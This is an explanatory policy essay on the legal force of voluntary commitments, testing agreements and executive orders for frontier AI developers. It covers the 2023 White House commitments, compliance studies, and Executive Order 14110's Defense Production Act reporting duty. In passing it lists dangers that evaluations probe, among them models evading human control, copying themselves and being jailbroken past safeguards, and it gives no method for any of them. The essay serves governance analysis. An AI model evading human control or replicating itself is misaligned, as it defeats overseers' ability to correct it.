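# Voluntary commitments and executive orders as ways of binding frontier AI developers

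## What makes a promise or a presidential order binding

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them at great expense and sell access to them. Before a release, the developer or an outside body may run a pre-deployment evaluation to test whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, for example, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. Since 2023 the US federal government has sought such tests mainly through company promises, negotiated agreements and presidential orders, and has made few formal rules.

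How much a document binds a company depends on what kind of document it is. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company to make. A testing agreement is a negotiated document under which a company gives a government body access to its models for evaluation. An executive order is a signed directive from the president to federal agencies. A regulation is a rule with the force of law that an agency makes using power given to it by Congress. A statute is a law passed by Congress.

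| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in law | No court or agency, unless some other law applies, such as a ban on deceiving customers | The company, at any time |
| Testing agreement | The company and the agency that signed it, as far as the terms go | Either party, if the terms amount to a contract | Both parties together, or one alone if the terms allow it |
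| Executive order | Federal agencies; a company only through a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president | The president, over his own officials; the courts, where a statute supplies a penalty | Any sitting president, with a new order; Congress, where it delegated the power; a court |
| Regulation | Everyone the rule covers | The agency and the courts | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; a court |
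| Statute | Everyone the statute covers | The agencies and courts it names, sometimes private parties too | Congress; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |

### How an order reaches a company

An executive order is often only an instruction to federal officials, though it looks like a law. The Constitution gives the president the executive power and charges him with seeing that the laws are carried out, so he may tell the officials under him how to do their jobs. They have good reason to comply, since he can dismiss most of them. He cannot dismiss the head of an AI company, who is outside the executive branch, and the power to impose new duties on private people belongs to Congress.

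An order that tells a company what to do needs a source of authority beyond the president's power over his own staff. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide written for members of Congress, gives the president's own constitutional powers and power delegated by Congress as the two possible sources. Orders based on the president's constitutional powers often concern foreign relations or the military. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone, and most rely on a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put defense contracts ahead of other customers' orders.

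*Reviewing Presidential Orders* (Manheim and Watts, 2019) distinguishes presidential instructions that carry the force of law from those that change nothing outside the government until an official acts on them. In 1934, for example, Franklin Roosevelt made it a crime to sell arms in the United States to Bolivia or Paraguay. Prosecutors later indicted a company for doing so, and the Supreme Court rejected the company's challenge. Richard Nixon's 1971 order froze prices and wages across the country, including those of private businesses, and threatened fines of up to $5,000 per violation. By contrast, Barack Obama's 2014 order for a $10.10 minimum wage for federal contractors' employees did not raise anyone's pay on the day he signed it, because it told agencies to write the wage into new contracts and the Labor Department to issue regulations. The distinction is not always clear, and a single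 order often contains both kinds of instruction.

The leading case on the limits of this power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. In the majority opinion (reprinted in FindLaw 2024), Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and he found neither source for Truman's order. Two statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met them and complained that the procedure in one was "much too cumbersome." Congress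 had also considered allowing seizures to settle labor disputes in 1947 and had voted the idea down.

Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately, and later courts have relied on his opinion more than on Black's. Presidential powers, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, "are not fixed but fluctuate" with the position Congress has taken. He described three situations:

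- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own power plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb," and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

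Nobody claimed that Congress had authorized the steel seizure. Truman also couldn't say that Congress had been silent, because it had set out other procedures for taking private property and he had used none of them. Jackson therefore treated the seizure as against the will of Congress, and he found no constitutional power that justified it.

A president who wanted to compel AI companies to submit their models for testing would probably claim authority under an existing, broadly worded statute. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs by executive order under a 1977 emergency statute that lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The justices held, six to three, that the statute gave him no such power (Howe, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). Chief Justice John Roberts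 wrote that the two words "cannot bear such weight." Only three of the six justices in the majority, including Roberts, relied on the doctrine that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over decisions of vast economic or political significance. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that other statutes might support most of the same tariffs with a few more procedural steps. An order compelling access to AI models under a loosely worded emergency law would invite the same objection, though a president might likewise find another statute that better supports it.

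### The clause that closes the courthouse door

Executive orders commonly end with an important standard paragraph stating that the order creates no "right or benefit" that a court could enforce against the government or anyone else. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the June 2026 order that called for a voluntary testing scheme, includes this paragraph.

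In *California v. EPA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, refused to review a complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency had brushed aside two executive orders when it wrote emission standards for aircraft. The orders concerned the effects of federal action on minority communities and on the states, and the agency had answered them with a few lines of boilerplate. The judges wrote that such orders are a president's directions to his officials and do not count as "law" that an outsider can enforce. The court could have reviewed the agency's analysis if it had fallen under a separate environmental statute.

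Even when a person can't enforce an executive order in court, the regulations issued under it may be enforceable. In the D.C. Circuit's *Mark Moyar v. DOD* (2024), a former official sought the records behind decisions on his security clearance, relying on an executive order that promised them. He couldn't enforce the order because of its no-rights clause. But the order also required agencies to write implementing regulations, and the court sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly considered whether Moyar could sue under those regulations.

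The clause prevents both AI developers and members of the public from suing to enforce an order. If an order told an agency to keep a company's unreleased model confidential and someone at the agency leaked it, the company could not sue on the order and would need to rely on a contract or a statute. A member of the public who thought the agency was neglecting its tests would face the same limit. But the clause does not protect an order from the kind of suit the steel companies brought. They argued that Truman had no power to issue his order, rather than asking the court to enforce it, and people can ordinarily bring that argument against the officials who carry out an order.

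### What a rulemaking adds, and what it costs

An agency can make binding rules only if a statute gives it the power to do so, and the president cannot grant that power himself. The Congressional Research Service describes a D.C. Circuit opinion to this effect about the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that had issued binding regulations since 1978. In the court's view, the relevant environmental act had never authorized those regulations, and an executive order could not be the council's only source of rulemaking power.

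An agency that a statute authorizes to make rules follows section 553 of the law governing federal rulemaking, set out in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, stating its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. Anyone interested may submit written comments. The agency considers them and publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone interested may later petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule. Courts have also come to require agencies to disclose the technical studies they relied on, as Manheim and Watts explain, and to answer every significant comment.

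Rulemaking produces a public record that a judge can check, and the record protects a rule against a change of government because a new administration's agency must still give reasons for rescinding it. Soon after Ronald Reagan took office, an agency rescinded a motor-vehicle safety standard from the Carter years. An insurer and others challenged the decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found in *State Farm* that the agency had not adequately justified it.

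Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), using figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years on average from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reported an average of 4.4 years for significant rules when the agency also asked for comments before it had a proposal. Agencies may simply be more likely to add that stage when a rule is contentious. A leading AI company replaces its best model several times in two and a half years.

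An agency can issue a rule faster by skipping notice and comment for "good cause," when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report from Congress's auditors, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of major interim final rules, which they issue before taking comments. Section 553 also exempts military and foreign affairs functions. A rule about testing models for their use in cyberattacks might plausibly qualify, which would let the government act faster but without most of the public record.

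### Force, durability and legitimacy

Legal force is the power of a court or agency to compel performance or punish a breach. The test is who could bring a case and what penalty they could ask for. Practical force is how much an instrument changes what companies do, compared with what they would have done anyway. A promise to run tests that a company already runs has very little practical force.

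People may comply with an order that has no legal basis or ignore one that is valid. Importers had paid more than $200 billion in tariffs under President Trump's orders, according to estimates made in 2025. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs, but those rulings were on hold during the appeals, so importers kept paying under orders that turned out to have no legal basis. A company facing an AI order of doubtful legality would similarly have to choose between complying now and refusing in the hope of winning in court later.

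Durability is how long an instrument's duties last without being weakened, especially when the government or a company's interests change. The test is what an opponent would have to do to end them. Executive orders stay in effect when a president leaves office, but a successor can cancel one immediately and without consulting anyone. Richards recounts how, between 1992 and 2009, presidents of alternating parties issued, revoked, restored and again revoked a requirement that federal contractors post a notice about union membership. Congress can make an order more durable by adopting it. In 1923, Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order, but it was unclear whether he had the power to include land under water. The Supreme Court later held that Congress had settled the matter by recognizing the reserve when it made Alaska a state.

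Legitimacy, the right to make the rule, is harder to measure. Its four parts are legal authority, public participation, openness, and accountability. An order can have strong legal authority but little public participation, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, so he need not publish a draft or take comments. A 1962 order by John F. Kennedy requires the budget office and the attorney general to review drafts, but there is no penalty for ignoring it, and presidents have issued significant orders without following it.

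### One duty in five forms

Take a simple duty: a developer gives a government testing body access to each new frontier model 30 days before release.

Suppose a company promises on its website to give a government testing body access to its models for 30 days before launch. This is a voluntary commitment, so nobody can sue the company simply for breaking its word. If it skips the 30 days because a competitor is about to launch, it may face bad press and angry officials, and a consumer-protection agency might ask whether the promise misled customers. A new president who dislikes the arrangement cannot revoke the company's promise, but he can tell the testing body to stop accepting models, which would leave the company with nobody to give access to.

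A testing agreement puts the same duty into a document that both sides sign, usually with terms on confidentiality and on what happens to the results. If the company refuses access, the government's options depend on what the document says. The government could sue for breach if the document is an enforceable contract. If it only records what the parties intend, or lets either of them leave on short notice, the company can withdraw. The new president can have the agency use its own exit clause or seek different terms.

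An executive order could handle the duty in two ways. The president might direct an agency to set up a scheme that companies can decline to join without breaking the law, as the June 2026 order did for access of "up to 30 days." Or he might direct the agency to demand access under a named statute. A company that refused would then risk whatever penalty the statute provides, and would probably go to court to argue, as the importers did, that the statute does not grant that much power. In both cases the new president can withdraw the order on his first day, but any contracts or regulations that agencies have made under it must be undone separately.

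An agency could regulate the release of AI models only if Congress had given it that power. Suppose Congress has. The agency publishes its proposal, and developers might object that 30 days is too long or that government computers are not secure enough to hold their models. The agency answers them and issues the rule. A company that refuses access now faces the penalties in the underlying statute, though it can ask a court to strike the rule down, arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or reasoned badly. The new president cannot cancel the rule with a signature, but he can tell the agency to start repealing it, which requires another proposal, another round of comments and an explanation that will stand up in court. Meanwhile, he may also discourage the agency from bringing cases, so the rule could lose much of its practical force well before it is repealed.

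If Congress writes the 30 days into a statute, a company that refuses can no longer argue that an agency or a president exceeded their legal authority. It can argue only that the statute is unconstitutional or that its model falls outside the definition. The new president has to persuade both houses to repeal the duty. If they refuse, he could still leave the testing body without staff. Developers would still have to give it 30 days' access, but nobody would be there to run the tests.

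## The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 no federal statute required an AI company to test a model before releasing it or to let the government examine it, so the Biden administration asked companies for voluntary commitments. In May the president and vice president met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 the White House announced that these four, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made eight commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

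### What the companies promised

The first commitment in the White House's July 2023 text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, concerns testing. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do, for every major public release within scope. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber abilities, the use of tools, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. They did not promise to act on the results, so a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep this promise. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not described a process linking the tests to the decision to release, or said whether outside experts would see the final version of a model or an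 earlier one.

The companies agreed only to "work toward" information sharing. Their one definite commitment was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Such a forum "can" share information about dangerous abilities or attempts to get around safeguards, but no company promised to tell the government about any particular finding.

The commitment on model weights is more specific. Weights are the files of numbers that hold a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a program for detecting insider threats, and to keep unreleased weights in a suitably secure environment.

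The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws that testing missed. They could start a new scheme or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty program, which pays people for finding software flaws. They also promised watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) for AI-generated sound and images, plus tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given file. This promise doesn't cover text, and it applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, for which there is no deadline.

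A sixth promise was to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the results of safety tests. The last two promises, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, are much vaguer. For example, the companies agreed to "protecting children" without giving any further detail.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What an outsider could not check |
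|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whether the company published test results | How hard the testers tried, and whether a bad result would have delayed the release |
| Information sharing | Whether the company had joined a forum | What it told the forum or the government |
| Security of weights | Very little, unless the company described its practices | Who had access, and whether the insider program worked |
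| Vulnerability reporting | Whether a reward program existed and which flaws it covered | Whether the company fixed what people reported |
| Watermarking | Whether files carried a mark and whether a detection tool existed | Whether the company was late, since it had no deadline |

Even precisely worded promises could not necessarily be verified. An inspector inside a company could have checked fairly easily whether it was protecting its model weights as promised, but the commitments gave nobody the right to inspect.

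The scope was also narrow. July promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded products already on sale and any new model that only matched them. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant the release date, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had a model in scope.

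Most of the companies that signed in September would have had almost no obligations under that test. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the same company's best previous model. It also added that signers would attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case," and that their testing and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws and their contracts.

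In both texts, companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." There is no end date or withdrawal procedure, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a new regulation is similar enough to a commitment to replace it.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the text, and applied them to all sixteen companies. They counted only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the full team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the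 commitments.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because it gives Palantir no points in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The companies averaged 34 percent on vulnerability reporting and 35 percent on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests covering every danger on the list. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing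 body (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI).

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. Only the sixth commitment, on model reports, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Amazon, for example, got no point for external red-teaming. But when the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signers about their progress, Amazon said that other companies had helped it develop red-teaming methods in areas such as chemical and biological risk. Amazon sent that reply in late January 2025, and Wang and colleagues would not have counted it.

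High scores can also mislead. Watermarking averaged 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. All sixteen companies received a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, whether or not they had shared anything there.

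Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies for the website AI Lab Watch, gave a similar verdict in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first promises. He said most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often weakly. The bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, but the commitment was worded so loosely that the companies arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments list self-replication as a danger. Meta responded that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which might come before self-replication.

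Stein-Perlman also faulted OpenAI because its bounty program excluded problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for vulnerability reporting. OpenAI may have changed its program between the two assessments, or the scorers may have read the promise differently. No official body was responsible for deciding which reading was right.

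Google's reply to the Brennan Center shows how easily a company can find activities to list under a vague heading. Under information sharing, Google listed its contributions to a federal research program and a safety benchmark, and its signing of the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. These may be useful, but none involves warning a government about a dangerous ability in a particular model.

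### Whether the promises changed anything

The companies were already doing some of what they promised. Robert Seamans, writing for New York University's Stern School of Business, assumed that all of them already tested their products before release and thought the use of outside testers was new. But OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find public evidence of external red-teaming at only eight of the sixteen companies.

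The clearest new development was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the July announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders must have been planning the forum before they made their promises public, so it may have led to the promises as much as it resulted from them. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House could have helped by officially endorsing information sharing, which could ease researchers' worries that antitrust law might limit cooperation between competitors on safety.

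Companies adopted other practices after July 2023. Google extended its watermarking tool to text and video and joined the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from. Amazon put invisible watermarks into its Nova image and video models. These steps are hard to attribute to the White House commitments. Google had made overlapping promises elsewhere, including in a 2024 accord on deceptive AI content in elections, and it went beyond the White House commitments when it began to watermark AI-generated writing.

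The scores seem to reflect habits that companies already had. The July signers averaged 69 percent and the September signers 45 percent, though both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fit the first group's business better. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but none of the sixteen earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

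A proper test of whether the commitments changed what companies did would need scores from before July 2023, but Wang and colleagues scored the companies at only one date. Their results could mean that the commitments had some effect, probably more on outside testing and cooperation between companies than on internal testing. They could also mean that companies promised work they would have done anyway.

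### A first step without a penalty

Supporters mostly defended the commitments as a quick start. The administration got its first signatures about two months after the May meeting, far faster than rulemaking. Several people told Transformer that the promises also let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies tested. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president for public policy, called the commitments a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.

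The administration presented the commitments as preparation for law, not a substitute for it. It described the July promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations," and in September it called the commitments a bridge to government action. It also consulted 20 other governments and linked the promises to the code of conduct the G7 was then preparing. When Apple signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) stated that the executive order of October 2023, which required some developers to report to the government, had "built on" the commitments. But the order's power over companies came from a statute, so the president did not need their promises to issue it.

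The main objection was that nothing would happen to a company that broke its commitments. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that the companies had not specified who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. A year later, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much of the follow-through. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

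These positions conflict less than they seem to. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation. The harder disagreement is over whether promises make regulation more likely. They can give legislators a draft to work from, but they can also make people feel that the problem has been dealt with. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would be a "building block" for regulation or a "blocker" to it. No federal regulation on the same issues has followed, though Congress might well have failed to act without the promises too.

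### Whether the commitments are still in effect

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place. Eight days after he took office, Amazon told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments."

Anthropic's position is less clear. Around the start of March 2025, it deleted the commitments from the section of its website that tracked its promises. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. A separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle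 AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Anthropic updated the page again in July 2026. The page matches the company's practices with related pledges, among them the Seoul commitments, the G7 code and the pledge on sexual images, but not with the 2023 commitments. Much of the work continues, including outside testing, bug bounties and model reports.

The Trump administration does not appear to have held any company to the 2023 commitments. It has sought new promises through the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 and the accord that company leaders signed that September.

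The 2023 commitments may have partly expired under their own terms. The clause on duration does not specify whose regulations would replace them. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework covers assessing dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, so a company could argue that law has replaced its promises on those subjects, though that argument would be harder to make about bug bounties.

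## The 2023 executive order that required companies to report

On October 30, 2023, seven weeks after the second group of companies signed the White House commitments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The 36-page order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the secretary of commerce to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Because the section relied on a statute, companies could not decline.

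### How the order reached companies

The statute was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets the president fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense", adding emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

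Biden's order used a less dramatic power in Title VII. The order does not name the provision, but Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues identified it as section 705 from the order's wording and officials' later statements (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, 2024). Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Willfully refusing to provide the information is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

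Barack Obama delegated this power in 2012 to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that also runs export controls. The bureau mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defense. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. The bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, almost 30 years before Biden's order told Commerce to use the power on that industry.

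### Which models and computers counted

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models," which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards against such uses.

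A company can't know before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order used the amount of computation as a provisional test. It required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed changes in September 2024 in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

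| What triggered a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second; the machines need not be in one data center |

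An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to require reporting would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40 percent of the maximum speed the run would take about 29 days. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip at the time, which can each perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

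Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could reach it in under 17 minutes.

The bureau wrote in its Federal Register notice that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. But the order also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a qualifying model, so a company could have to report to the government before training one.

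### What companies had to disclose

Developers had to report their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They had to share the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

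The July 2023 commitments cover several of these subjects, but the order required companies to give the government the results. It also let officials ask confidentially about the security of model weights, on which most companies that signed the commitments had published little or nothing.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Officials would then know where in the country someone could carry out a very large training run.

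Section 4.2 gave the government no power to block a release, set a passing score or test a model itself. A company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day without violating the reporting duty. Because the interim rule covered only tests "that the company has conducted," a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report.

Officials sometimes described the duty as stronger than it was. In January 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar." Boak (2024) reported his remarks in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* and noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests.

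A separate part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. This part relied on the 1977 emergency statute that President Trump later used for his tariffs. Boak reported that Commerce had a draft of the rule by January 2024.

### From a survey to an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning qualifying models. That day Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was requiring companies to tell it whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data.

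Almost nothing else became public for months. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues could find no official details of the requirements beyond the order itself. The survey had clear legal force, but Section 705 generally bars the government from publishing confidential business information that it collects, so outsiders can't tell whether any company changed a test or delayed a release because of the survey.

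The proposed rule of September 11, 2024 would have replaced this single survey with regular reports. Suppose that in March a company planned to begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in August. It would have to email the bureau about the run by April 15, because the notice due that day covered the next six months. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any request for clarification. It would continue to file every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row without a qualifying run or cluster.

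Under this schedule, officials would have learned about large training runs months in advance, but they might have received test results only after a model's release. For example, a company that finished testing in late November and released the model in December might not have had to report the results until it answered the questions that followed its January 15 notice.

Reporting would have taken companies little time. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all new respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 of them. It accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and asked in particular how often companies should report and how it should store such sensitive information.

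The bureau did not finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a proposal that was never finalized. The bureau had proposed it 317 days after Biden signed the order, which left 131 days before the next inauguration. Finishing a significant rule in that time would have been unusually fast, since Public Citizen found that such rules take about two and a half years on average.

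### Whether a defense-production law covers AI oversight

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned the order's legality from early on. Nobody had sued by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it.

Some early objections to the order's use of the Defense Production Act were weak, and Bullock and colleagues called them "legally dubious." Critics said that the act concerned production, not restriction, but the reporting duty in section 4.2 of the order didn't restrict what a developer could build or sell. They also said that AI was not a national emergency, but section 705 of the act doesn't require one.

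Mehra (2025) made a better argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Congress wrote the act to ensure that the country has the goods it needs for defense, and presidents have generally used it that way, for example to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and to obtain ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 705 exists to help administer the act, so a demand for information should serve one of the act's purposes, and learning whether a chatbot could help a terrorist does not obviously help supply goods for defense.

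Part of Mehra's evidence is less convincing. She quotes aims such as reducing fraud, bias and the displacement of workers to show that the reporting duty had strayed from defense, but those phrases come from the opening sections, which cover the whole order. The reporting duty itself is in Section 4.2, which has a narrower stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

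In its Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department began its defense of the reporting duty with the military's suppliers. Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and the department expected them to use much more. It argued that the government therefore needed to know which companies were building the strongest models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. This argument fits section 705 well, since the section expressly covers studies of industry's ability to support the national defense.

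The argument is harder to make for tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Commerce said the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract dangerous capabilities. The government could justify questions about almost any dangerous product this way. But Congress has since included homeland security in "national defense," which makes the connection less remote than it would have been in 1950.

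A court would probably have upheld the January 2024 survey, which resembled the bureau's ordinary work. Permanent quarterly reporting on a model's dangers looks more like regulation of an industry and would have been more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision would have helped a challenger arguing that the government was stretching an old statute. But the statute in that case never mentioned tariffs, whereas section 705 expressly lets the president "require such reports."

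Another risk of using the act was that a later administration could cite Biden's reporting duty as a precedent for much more intrusive demands. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop its limits on the use of its Claude models, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, he probably meant the power in Title I to compel companies, which the analysis called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's requests for information. The analysis added that Biden's order would make it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act does not cover AI at all, though Anthropic could still dispute a particular demand.

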